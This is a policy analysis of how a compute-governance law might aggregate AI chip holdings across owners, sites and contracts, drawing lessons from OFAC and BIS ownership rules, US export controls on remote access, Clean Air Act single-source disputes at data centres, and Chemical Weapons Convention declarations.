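The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), keeps a list of "blocked persons", the people and organisations whose property Americans must freeze. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) also treats an unlisted company as a blocked person if blocked persons together own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or through other companies.

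To apply the rule, a bank first adds up the blocked persons' holdings. If two blocked persons each own 25 per cent of a company, the total is 50 per cent and the rule applies to the company, even if the two have no connection to each other. Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* (2014) points out that this reversed OFAC's earlier position. Before the change, two blocked persons could each have owned 49 per cent of a company without triggering the rule.

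The bank then works down the chain one company at a time. Suppose a blocked person owns 50 per cent of company A, which owns 50 per cent of company B. Company A counts as blocked, so its whole stake in B counts as a blocked person's stake, and B is blocked too. Yet the person's economic share of B is only 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). If B owned 50 per cent of a third company, that company would also be blocked, although the person's share of it would be only 12.5 per cent.

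According to Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014), if blocked persons own less than half of a company, that company's own investments are excluded from the calculation entirely. If a blocked person owns 49 per cent of A, and A owns all of B, the rule covers neither company, even though the person's 49 per cent economic share in B is larger than the one-eighth share the rule can reach in other cases.

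Mondaq's *OFAC Revises SDN Ownership Guidance* (2014) notes that the guidance is based on ownership, not control. If a blocked person runs a company but owns only 45 per cent of it, the automatic rule does not apply to the company. OFAC advises caution when dealing with such companies and warns that it may act against them individually.

### Owners who act together

A compute law could copy OFAC's method of tracing ownership down a chain of companies. OFAC's method of adding owners' stakes together would be harder to copy, because OFAC adds only the stakes of owners already on its list, and a compute law has no such list. Adding every shareholder's stake would give 100 per cent for every company, regardless of who directs it, so the law needs some other basis for treating two owners as one.

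US securities law combines the holdings of investors who agree to act together. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5 per cent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, and people who act as a group in buying, holding or selling shares count as one person. Three funds with 2 per cent each must therefore report their combined 6 per cent if they agree to vote out the board, but not if they each dislike the board and have no agreement. The regulator can use circumstantial evidence to prove an agreement. The rules also count shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days.

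Suppose five start-ups with no shareholder in common each own 16 H100s and agree to train a model together. No ownership test connects them, but a rule on acting in concert would count their chips together, for a total of 80. That rule would apply from the day they agreed, whereas the MIRI draft's joint-work test applies only once someone has networked the chips to work together. As evidence of an agreement, an authority could look for a contract dividing the rights to the finished model, a shared team of engineers, or orders placed on the same terms in the same week.

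The law would have to cover only agreements about how the chips will be used. Otherwise, five companies that negotiated a joint discount from a supplier would count as one. It could also copy the 60-day rule, so that a company would have to count someone else's chips if it had an option to take them over within 60 days.

### The 25 per cent convention

Laws against money laundering commonly use a threshold of 25 per cent to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, includes anyone with a stake of 25 per cent or more, and normally calculates indirect stakes by multiplying the percentages down the chain. The table applies both methods to the chips of the last company in each chain. It covers only ownership, although the EU regulation also includes people who control a company by other means.

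| A person's position | Economic share | Caught by OFAC's method? | Caught at 25 per cent, multiplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns half of A, which owns half of B | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Owns half of A, which owns half of B, which owns half of C | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| Owns 49% of A, which owns all of B | 49% | No | Yes |
| Owns 20% of A and runs it | 20% | No | No |

The lower figure works well for deciding which owners a bank should know about, but less well for adding up chips. If four people each own 25 per cent of a company, its chips would count towards all four people's totals. An investment fund with 25 per cent of each of eight cloud companies would have to declare all eight companies' chips, even if it had no power to run jobs on them. But if five associates each owned 20 per cent of a company, its chips would count towards none of their totals. A compute law could sensibly require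 companies to name every owner above 25 per cent, while using a stricter test to decide whose chips to add together.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, long took a narrower approach than OFAC. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American goods, but a legally separate subsidiary could usually buy freely unless BIS had listed it too. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so two listed companies holding 30 and 20 per cent reach the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Like OFAC's rule, the Affiliates Rule tests ownership, not control. BIS also works down ownership chains as OFAC does, according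 to Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025).

If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest ones apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) adds that an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* reports that the Entity List had about 3,400 names at the time, and that the firm Kharon anticipated in an analysis that the rule could affect thousands of subsidiaries. A trade lawyer quoted in the article thought listed companies might restructure to avoid the rule. On paper, they could do so by reducing a stake from 50 to 49 per cent.

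The rule has had little testing in practice because it was in force for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn the rule nor changed its substance. As of December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

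### Chip totals under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes three tiers. Eighteen close allies had almost free access, arms-embargoed countries such as China had none, and each country in between could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. Companies that met strict security conditions could receive more.

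The rule also had an allowance for small orders, which did not count toward the country's allocation. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), each customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is 1,699 H100s at the article's figure of 15,832 TPP per chip. BIS would have added up each customer's orders over the year, so a customer that ordered 1,000 chips in March and another 1,000 in September would have needed a licence, even though each order was within the allowance.

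The total reset every calendar year and applied to each final recipient separately. Thirty companies in the same country could have received a combined 50,970 H100s in a year, more than the country's entire allocation, without using any of that allocation. To prevent this, BIS would have had to treat the thirty companies as one recipient.

For some purposes the rule did treat a corporate group as a whole. A company's treatment depended on where its ultimate parent had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could not get better treatment by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia. American cloud companies with permission to build worldwide had to keep at least half their total AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. To comply, a company had to add up its group's compute and break it down by country, much as it would for a compute declaration.

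BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported. It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. An earlier restriction on sales to companies with Chinese parents remained, but Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through their overseas subsidiaries without the required licences. BIS responded with guidance that its requirements had covered those subsidiaries since 2023.

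### Counting access instead of purchases

The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and added a control based on the compute a data centre provides to certain customers, whoever owns the chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote access (the capacity of about 758 H100s) to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

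Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across linked data centres, separate sites that operate as a single pool of computing. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data between sites as signs of such a link. A customer renting 400 H100s at each of two linked sites therefore has a combined 800, which is above the threshold. If the sites were independent, the rule would not add the two sets of chips together.

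It is less clear whether BIS adds different customers together. Katten describes compute provided to "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes access by such "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s at one data centre, they would be above the threshold under WilmerHale's wording but not under Katten's. WilmerHale's wording would also make it harder to evade the threshold by dividing a contract among subsidiaries.

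BIS also interprets its 2023 restriction as covering chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is a company from a restricted country. Primary means more than half of the centre's total compute. The two tests catch different customers:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s the customer rents | More than half? | More than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
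| 100,000 | 40,000 | No | Yes (633 million) |

A compute law that relied only on a percentage would miss the second customer, whose 40,000 chips matter far more than the first customer's 600.

The new control also applies when an intermediary uses the compute, as when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company that rents no compute itself. It can apply after chips are delivered, too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre begins to provide restricted access using chips it already has, the party making the change needs authorisation from BIS.

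WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to do all of this. The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Congress has considered a bill to extend export controls to remote access but has not passed it. A new compute law could avoid this doubt by giving the authority power over access.

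### Four parties with rights in the same chips

Suppose a building contains 800 H100s. A finance company has title to them, and a property company leases out the building. An operator has a contract to run the machines and manage access. An AI developer has reserved 720 of the chips for three years and decides what runs on them.

| Party | Legal right | What the party can do | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
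| Finance company | Title to the chips | Sell them, or take them back if payments stop | Purchase and finance contracts |
| Property company | Lease of the building | Enforce the terms of the lease | Lease and electricity bills |
| Operator | Operating contract | Admit or disconnect users | Service contract and access logs |
| Developer | Right to run jobs | Choose the work for 720 chips | Reservation contract and invoices |

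If the law counts only the chips a developer owns, a developer that uses only chips owned by a finance company has none to declare. Tracing the finance company's shareholders would not identify the developer if it owns no shares in the company.

A compute law could define control of a set of chips as the power to decide what work they do, or to keep others from using them, whether that power comes from ownership, a contract or an informal understanding. It should also cover anyone on whose behalf another person exercises that power. This would include a company that pays a contractor to train a model and receives the finished weights, even if the company never logs in to a machine.

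Accountants already apply a similar test. Under the international standard IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if the customer has the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using an identified asset and the right to direct its use. The developer's contract would probably meet this test if it identified the 720 chips, but might not if the operator could supply any 720 available chips. A compute law should leave out the requirement for an identified asset, since interchangeable chips train a model just as well. An authority could still use a company's lease accounting as a starting point.

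The best evidence in the contract would be a right to choose the jobs and keep other customers off the machines. Other terms could support it:

- payment for the full capacity, whether or not the customer uses it;
- priority that lets the customer's jobs interrupt everyone else's;
- administrator access, or a say in who else receives it;
- a veto over moving or selling the chips;
- an option to buy them cheaply at the end, or a duty to cover any loss in their value.

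Some of these terms also have innocent uses. A bank may want a veto over selling the chips because they secure its loan, but the veto does not let it choose what runs on them. The bank should count the chips only if it takes them over after a default. Contract length also matters. A customer who reserves chips for three years has them for much of their useful life, while one who rents them for an afternoon has little lasting power over them. If thousands of customers rent by the hour, the operator should count the capacity, because it decides who gets access.

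The developer in the example would declare 720 H100s, and the operator would declare the remaining 80 if it rented them out by the hour. Counting chips this way is more informative than counting them by legal title, but an authority has to read contracts to do it.

### When the owner is unknown

A percentage test is easy to apply if the ownership figures are accurate, but nominees, who hold shares in their own names on someone else's behalf, can falsify them. If 625 nominees for the same person each appear to own a company with 16 H100s, an authority using OFAC's method would count 625 unconnected owners.

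These companies would not need much money. CSIS puts the cost of 50,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, so a set of 16 would cost about $400,000. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many small companies to tell FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that also collects currency reports, who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control over them. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there must still report. The Affiliates Rule also leaves out US companies. An American compute authority would therefore have no general federal register showing who owns or controls a domestic shell company.

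Registers elsewhere have gaps too. Many have relied on what companies report about themselves, with little checking. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement to open registers of beneficial owners to the general public because it interfered too much with privacy. Public authorities kept their access, but a chip seller checking a customer may find less information about its owners.

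BIS puts the burden of missing information on companies. Under its new remote-access control, a supplier must be able to show what checks a data centre makes on its customers' ownership and control. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A compute law could similarly require a company to declare its chips, however few it had, if it could not show who controlled them, so that withholding this information would not keep a small set out of the count.

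This would not expose a nominee who gave a plausible false answer. Evidence of use might, because the nominee would also have to explain who paid the $400,000 and why another company's engineers had the passwords. The authority could not investigate every set of 16 chips this way, so it would need a reason to look, such as a tip from an employee or several small companies paying from the same bank account.

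With a fixed ownership percentage, companies know whether the rule applies to them, but they also know how far to reduce a stake to avoid it. A test based on who controls the use of the chips is harder to avoid through paperwork, but control is much harder to prove. OFAC's practice suggests a way to use both tests. A compute authority could automatically aggregate companies in which the same owner holds at least 50 per cent, and add others by written decision when it had evidence that one person controlled their chips. Companies added by decision could appeal, and would have to file a combined declaration only from the date of the decision unless they had lied about their owner.

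## Clean air permits: when several sites count as one

American air pollution law also has a common-control test, but two sites under common control count as one only if they are close together and belong to the same industry. Companies and regulators have argued over these conditions since 1980 and are now arguing over them at AI data centres.

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme has required a company to get a special permit before it builds a "major" source of pollution. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, sets out the thresholds in a legal notice about two data centre campuses in San Antonio. Where the air meets federal standards, a source is generally major if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons in some industries. In San Antonio, which has a serious ozone problem, the threshold is 50 tons of either nitrogen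 oxides or volatile organic compounds, the pollutants that form ozone.

The owner of a major source must let the public comment before construction begins and must install strict pollution controls. In places like San Antonio, the owner must also match the lowest achievable emission rate, regardless of cost, and offset the new pollution with cuts elsewhere in the region. Smaller sources need only a simpler permit, sometimes without public notice. A company that plans to emit 280 tons a year therefore has a lot to gain if the regulator treats its project as two sources of 140 tons each.

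### Three conditions

Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulations, quoted in Vorys' *New USEPA Title V and NSR Guidance* (2019), treat polluting activities as one source if they belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent properties, and are under common control. Activities share a grouping if their codes in the government's old list of industries begin with the same two digits.

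Suppose a company builds two factories as one project in an area with clean air. Each could emit 140 tons of solvent vapour a year, and the permit threshold is 250 tons.

| The two factories | Same industry? | Adjacent? | Common control? | Compared with 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two furniture factories, side by side | Yes | Yes | Yes | 280: major |
| Two furniture factories, 30 miles apart | Yes | No | Yes | 140 and 140: not major |
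| A furniture factory beside a printing works | No | Yes | Yes | 140 and 140: not major |
| Two furniture factories, side by side, with unrelated owners | Yes | Yes | No | 140 and 140: not major |

The company does not need the major permit if it avoids any one of the conditions. Under the MIRI draft treaty, by contrast, any one link is enough for chips to count together.

For the most toxic pollutants, the Act drops the industry condition. A group of sources in one contiguous area under common control is major if it could emit 10 tons a year of any one of these pollutants, or 25 tons of them combined. If the furniture factory and the printing works each emitted 6 tons of formaldehyde a year, together they would be a major source of it, even though they would still count as two separate sources of solvent vapour.

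All these totals depend on a plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could emit running at full capacity all year. An owner who promises to run the plant less can lower the total only if the promise is enforceable.

### Alabama Power and the 1980 rules

The Clean Air Act defines a source as any building, structure, facility or installation that emits pollution. EPA's 1978 rules extended this to any combination of equipment and operations on adjacent land with a common owner. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that EPA could treat several units as one facility, but only if the combination fitted one of the Act's four terms.

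EPA responded in August 1980 with the three conditions, meant to match the "common sense notion of a plant". The new industry condition stopped unrelated businesses from counting as one just because they had the same owner and address. As an exception, a support facility takes the industrial code of the plant it mainly serves, so a boiler house that supplies steam to the furniture factory next door counts as furniture making.

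The agency also considered asking whether two activities depended on each other, but rejected the idea because every case would have required a detailed study of how the businesses worked. It set no maximum distance, saying only that it would decide case by case and did not intend to combine activities many miles apart along a pipeline or power line.

### How near is adjacent?

Despite that decision, EPA later used links between sites as evidence that they were adjacent. If a pipeline joined two plants and neither could operate without the other, the agency might treat them as adjacent even if they were several miles apart. Morgan Lewis' *Aggregation of Emissions Units for Purposes of Defining “Major” Sources* describes a memorandum by EPA official William Wehrum that made physical distance the most important factor for oil and gas sites. Another official, Gina McCarthy, revoked it two years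 later under a new administration.

The dispute reached the courts in a case involving Summit Petroleum, which owned a gas plant in Michigan and about 100 wells that supplied it. The plant removed hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas, from the wells' output. According to Justia's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012), the plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, the threshold for a separate operating permit called a Title V permit. Adding even a few wells would take Summit over it. The wells were spread over about 43 square miles, but EPA argued that they were adjacent to the plant because the wells and plant worked together.

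The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one in *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012). Judge Suhrheinrich's majority opinion held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. The court did not decide how close sites must be. ALL4's *The Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Rejects U.S. EPA’s Functional Interrelatedness Test* explains that it sent the case back for EPA to decide whether the wells were close enough in the ordinary, geographical sense. Judge Moore dissented, calling EPA's attention to how the sites worked together "both reasonable (and thus worthy of deference) and correct" (quoted by the Fulbright Fracking Blog, 2012).

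EPA then told its regional offices to follow the ruling only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. A company's scattered wells would have counted as one source in Texas but as many in Michigan. An industry group sued, and in 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down the instruction because EPA's own regulations required it to apply the Act uniformly nationwide. EPA amended those regulations in 2016 so that it could follow a regional court's ruling only in that region. A compute treaty could have the same problem if national courts disagreed about what "co-located" means, so it would need one body with the power to settle it.

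For oil and gas, EPA set a distance in 2016. Two onshore sites are adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment, such as storage tanks. This rule is much easier to apply, but a driller can avoid having its sites' emissions added together by placing the sites slightly more than a quarter of a mile apart, or by buying a second tank so that they don't share one.

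In other industries, "adjacent" still has no fixed distance. Idsal (2019), in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, told EPA's regional offices to consider only physical proximity. Beveridge & Diamond's *Clean Air Act Single Source Determinations* describes this as a return to EPA's 1980 position. Two plots on opposite sides of a road can still be adjacent. State agencies that issue their own permits can interpret the term differently.

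### Who controls the neighbour?

The regulations don't define common control. If one company owns both plants, they are clearly under common control. The question is harder when two separate companies work closely together, as when one burns gas from the other's landfill. EPA used to treat this kind of dependence as possible evidence of control.

In February 2018, Pennsylvania's environmental agency asked EPA about Meadowbrook Energy, which planned to process gas from a landfill owned by Keystone Sanitary Landfill. EPA's reply (2018) narrowed the test for common control, so that one company controls another only if it can dictate decisions that could affect whether air pollution rules apply to the other company or whether that company complies with them. According to Mondaq's *EPA Modifies Source Determination Test, Narrows Common Control Criteria* (2018), neither company would have directly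 controlled the other, so EPA concluded that the landfill and the gas plant were separate sources.

Some such pairs could still count as a single source under the new test. The owner of a landfill in Ocean County, New Jersey, asked the agency to reverse a 2009 decision that combined it with a neighbouring plant that burned the landfill's gas for energy. EPA (2019) replied that it would now assess the facts differently, but still thought it reasonable to treat the two as a single source.

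Under the Meadowbrook test, control means power over particular decisions rather than general influence. Suppose a landfill sells all its gas to one buyer. The buyer could ruin the landfill's business by leaving, but it can't order the landfill to install a filter, so it has no control. If the contract lets the buyer decide what pollution equipment the landfill uses, the buyer probably does have control. Companies that want to stay separate therefore have a reason to write contracts that leave each of them in charge of its own compliance.

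### Building in stages

The three conditions add up activities in different places, but a company can also divide a project over time. Suppose the owner in the first row of the table builds one furniture factory now and the other next door two years later. The first emits only 140 tons, so it isn't major. The second is an addition to a source that is still below the threshold, and in clean-air areas such an addition needs a major permit only if it could emit 250 tons by itself. The owner ends up with a 280-ton source without ever needing a major permit.

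EPA treats successive projects as one if they are substantially related, technically or economically. The second factory might depend on drying equipment in the first, or the investment might make sense only if the owner built both. In either case, the regulator could add the two projects' emissions together and require a major permit. EPA adopted this test in 2009, suspended it, and reinstated it in 2018. It presumes that projects at least three years apart are not substantially related unless evidence shows a link. Building two projects at the same time does not by itself make them related.

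Once a source is major, the thresholds for later changes are much lower. Adding 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year can require another major permit. An owner could split a 60-ton expansion into two 30-ton changes, so regulators apply the same test to these changes.

### Agreeing to stay below the threshold

A company can lawfully avoid a major permit by accepting a limit on its emissions. If the owner of the two furniture factories agrees to use less solvent, so that their combined emissions cannot exceed 240 tons, regulators call the factories a synthetic minor source. The factories could still physically emit enough to be a major source, but the limit brings their legal potential to emit below the threshold.

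An inspector must be able to enforce the limit. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), a federal court in Colorado held that limits on operating hours or production count, but that a limit on total emissions alone does not. An inspector can check on any day how long a machine has run. An annual emissions total is much harder to enforce, because nobody knows whether the company has exceeded it until enough emissions have accumulated.

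EPA also has a policy against sham limits, meaning limits that a company accepts without intending to comply. The agency can look at the company's loan applications, production forecasts and public statements. If the company promised the regulator it would run one shift a day but showed its bank a business plan with three, EPA can disregard the limit. The business plan is much better evidence of purpose than the size of the plant, because the company wrote it for a bank that needed an accurate figure.

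If the company later asks to lift the limit, and the plant would then be major, the company must meet the requirements for a new major source as though it had not yet built the plant. This rule has no look-back period, so a company that accepted a limit in 2010 to stay below the threshold cannot have it lifted in 2030 and avoid review because the plant is old.

### Small units in the EU's carbon market

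The European Union has a similar problem in its Emissions Trading System, which requires large emitters of greenhouse gases to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. Under Directive 2003/87/EC, the system covers an installation that burns fuel if its total rated heat input is above 20 megawatts. The operator adds up the rated heat input of every boiler, turbine and engine in the installation, including those in associated activities that are on the same site and technically connected. Because the rule uses rated capacity, a data centre's backup generators can bring it under the system even if they rarely run.

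The operator leaves units below 3 megawatts out of the sum. An installation with three 8-megawatt boilers is covered because they total 24 megawatts. Nine boilers of 2.9 megawatts total 26.1, but an installation with only those boilers is not covered, because none of them count. Once an installation is covered, its permit must include the small units too. If the site with three 8-megawatt boilers also has two of 2 megawatts, all five go into the permit.

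A compute law could borrow this two-step rule. It might ignore sets smaller than two H100-equivalents when deciding whether a company must declare, but require the company to list them if its other chips exceeded the threshold. The floor would have to be low enough that splitting a large holding into sets below it would be impractical. With a threshold of 16 and a floor of two, a company with 640 H100s would have to put each one in a separate place to keep them all out of the count. With a floor of eight, it could keep a standard eight-chip server out of the count by removing one chip.

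### The San Antonio campuses

Many AI data centres now have their own gas power plants because developers can't get enough electricity from the grid quickly. Which permit a developer needs can depend on whether the data centre and its power plant count as one source. EPA has gathered its guidance for data centre developers on one web page. According to Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, the guidance includes ways to keep nearby sites under common control from being counted together.

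In July 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project, the Sierra Club and Public Citizen gave notice that they intended to sue over the two campuses in San Antonio. Vantage, a data centre company, has 151 backup diesel generators there, and its partner VoltaGrid is building gas plants totalling 423 megawatts. The companies obtained four minor permits, one for each set of generators and one for each gas plant. The Environmental Integrity Project argues that each campus should count as a single source. The table gives the group's figures for the Omicron Drive campus, in tons a year.

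| | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Backup generators, permit limit | 99.8 | 22.62 |
| Gas plant, permit limit | 49.97 | 215.14 |
| Both, permit limits | 149.77 | 237.76 |
| Both, the groups' estimate of full potential | 3,447.13 | 759.56 |
| Threshold for a major source | 50 | 250 |

The permit limits are very close to the thresholds. The first permit for the generators took effect in February 2024, when the threshold for nitrogen oxides was 100 tons. The area's classification changed in July, which lowered the threshold to 50 tons, and the gas plant received its permit in October with a limit of 49.97. The Clean Air Act allows a company to choose a limit just under the threshold if it keeps to that limit, so these figures are not an offence in themselves, though similar figures in a bank's records might suggest structuring.

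Adding the two parts together makes the campus a major source of nitrogen oxides, since the total of 149.77 tons is above both the old threshold and the new one. The carbon monoxide total of 237.76 tons is below the threshold, so the groups' claim about carbon monoxide depends on a second argument, that the permits lack the operating limits, controls and monitoring needed to make their totals enforceable. The groups calculate what the campus could emit if the gas engines ran all year and each diesel generator ran for 876 hours. If emissions rise in proportion to running time, the generators' permit limit of 99.8 tons allows only about 43 hours each.

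The two parts of each campus are clearly close together. They have different industrial codes, but the groups argue that the gas plants are support facilities because they exist only to power the data centres. Control is likely to be harder to prove. Vantage and VoltaGrid are separate companies, and the groups rely partly on the companies calling their arrangement a partnership. Under the Meadowbrook test, the groups would need evidence that one company can dictate the other's decisions about air pollution, or that someone else can dictate both companies' decisions. A contract to buy all of a plant's electricity would not be enough.

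WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) calls the groups' argument novel and advises developers to record the reasons for their permitting decisions as they make them. The notice contains only allegations. The groups also argue that the generators and the gas plant at Omicron Drive are each major on their own, so they could win even if the two are not added together. They do not ask for the two campuses to count as one source, even though the same companies are developing both.

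A campus can also grow in stages. The permit for Omicron Drive first covered 22 diesel generators, then 86 after a revision in May 2025. According to the Texas Tribune, the developers of the Stargate data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, have built 10 gas turbines and 62 backup generators, and want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. A regulator who suspected that the stages were one project could ask whether the plans, contracts or financing for the first turbines already included the later ones.

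### The xAI turbines

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has faced similar complaints in and around Memphis, but those disputes are mostly about which turbines count in the first place. NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) recounts that members of the public found 35 turbines without permits at xAI's first data centre there, Colossus I. In January 2025, an xAI affiliate applied for a synthetic minor permit for 15 turbines. It estimated that they would emit 9.5 tons of formaldehyde a year, just under the threshold of 10.

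For its second data centre, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) accepted that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary if each stayed for less than 12 months. The department considered them apart from the "separate standalone" project for a permanent power plant at the same address. By February 2026 the site had 27 turbines. The NAACP calculated that together they could emit several times the 250-ton threshold for nitrogen oxides. It argues that federal rules treat a turbine on a trailer as stationary unless it moves while operating.

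All the violations alleged in the notice concern that one address, so nobody had to prove that separate sites formed a single source. The closest thing to a dispute about aggregation was a letter from the NAACP asking the state to include all the turbines on the site in the draft permit for the permanent plant, as reported in Memphis Flyer's *NAACP Sends Letter in Opposition to Southaven xAI Permit*. The state approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. In April, opponents appealed on other grounds, objecting to xAI's pollution modelling and the lack of offsets, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

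By July, the site had 69 portable turbines with a combined rated capacity of about 1,776 megawatts. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) still treats them as mobile sources and gives each turbine its own retirement date. Most must stop within 12 months of arriving, but 13 cleaner models may run until the end of 2026. The first turbines arrived on 1 August 2025, and the last may stay until 14 July 2027, so the site can use temporary turbines for almost two years despite the state's original one-year limit. The order bars new portable turbines after 15 July 2026, which prevents the site from extending this period indefinitely.

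EPA's national emission standards have a separate category for temporary turbines, with a limit of 24 months. According to Clark Hill, a law firm, an operator may not replace one temporary turbine with another to avoid the permit requirement. A compute law that exempts short-term use would need the same restriction. If it exempted chips that stayed at a site for less than 90 days, a company could keep the site full by replacing them every 89 days. The period should run from the day the first chips arrive and restart only after the site has been empty for a while.

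### What would carry over to compute

The proximity condition would be a serious mistake in a compute law, because a developer could train one model in two cities and have each half counted separately. The single-site rule in Executive Order 14110 has the same gap. Distance matters in air law because a permit regulates a particular plant and its effect on the surrounding air, but a model's capability doesn't depend on whether the chips that trained it were next to each other.

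A compute authority needs something closer to the functional test that the court rejected in the Summit case. The majority rejected that test as an interpretation of the word "adjacent", so a legislature could still write it into law as a separate condition. EPA's 1980 objection would still apply, because the authority would have to investigate how each pair of sites worked together. The law could limit that work by naming shared equipment as the evidence of a link, as the oil and gas rule does. For data centres, the equivalent could be a common system for assigning jobs, shared storage for a model's weights, or a leased line between the sites.

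The industry condition would serve no obvious purpose in a compute rule. A company could split its chips between a banking subsidiary and a film studio and still train a model just as well.

EPA's narrower test of control would be more useful. Adapted to compute, it would count one company as controlling another if it can dictate the other's decisions about how many chips to use, how to connect them or what to run on them. That would exclude a supplier or large customer that merely has bargaining power, and an authority would know which contract clauses to read. The test would still have to cover informal understandings as well as contracts.

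Enforceable limits are less suited to compute. An owner of 40 H100s might offer to use no more than 16 of them, but could quickly switch the others back on. The authority could rely on that promise only if it monitored the chips, and it can't monitor chips that nobody has declared. A limit should therefore ease the requirements that follow a declaration, such as frequent inspections, without removing the duty to declare. If the owner later wanted to use all 40, the authority could follow the clean air rule and apply every requirement for a new 40-chip site before lifting the limit.

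## Chemical weapons declarations: plant, plant site and national total

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like clean air law, needs a rule for when several plants count as one, but its rule has to work in nearly every country. The treaty bans chemical weapons but lets industry make chemicals that have both military and civilian uses. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. To make such chemicals harder to divert to weapons, each state must declare its larger chemical factories every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects some of them. The OPCW has run this system since 1997.

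Companies report to a national authority, which reports to the OPCW. In the UK, a company commits an offence if it fails to file and has no reasonable excuse, according to the government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025).

The Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with the fewest peaceful uses and has its own national ceiling. Schedule 2 includes the incapacitating agent BZ and thiodiglycol, a precursor (ingredient) of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. States must also declare factories that make large amounts of unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes most carbon compounds but not polymers.

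### Unit, plant and plant site

The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three sizes of facility. A unit is the combination of equipment necessary to make, process or consume a chemical, such as a reactor and its vessels. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more units. A plant site is the "local integration" of one or more plants under one operational control, together with shared services such as offices, utilities and a laboratory. A factory with four production buildings, each with three reactors, would normally be one plant site with four plants and twelve units.

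OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for states, describes confusion between a plant and a unit as one of the most common problems in declaring factories that make unscheduled chemicals. It generally advises treating a building with several sets of equipment as one plant, though several connected buildings can also form a single plant. Some thresholds apply to each plant, so a company that called every reactor a plant would have a smaller total per plant.

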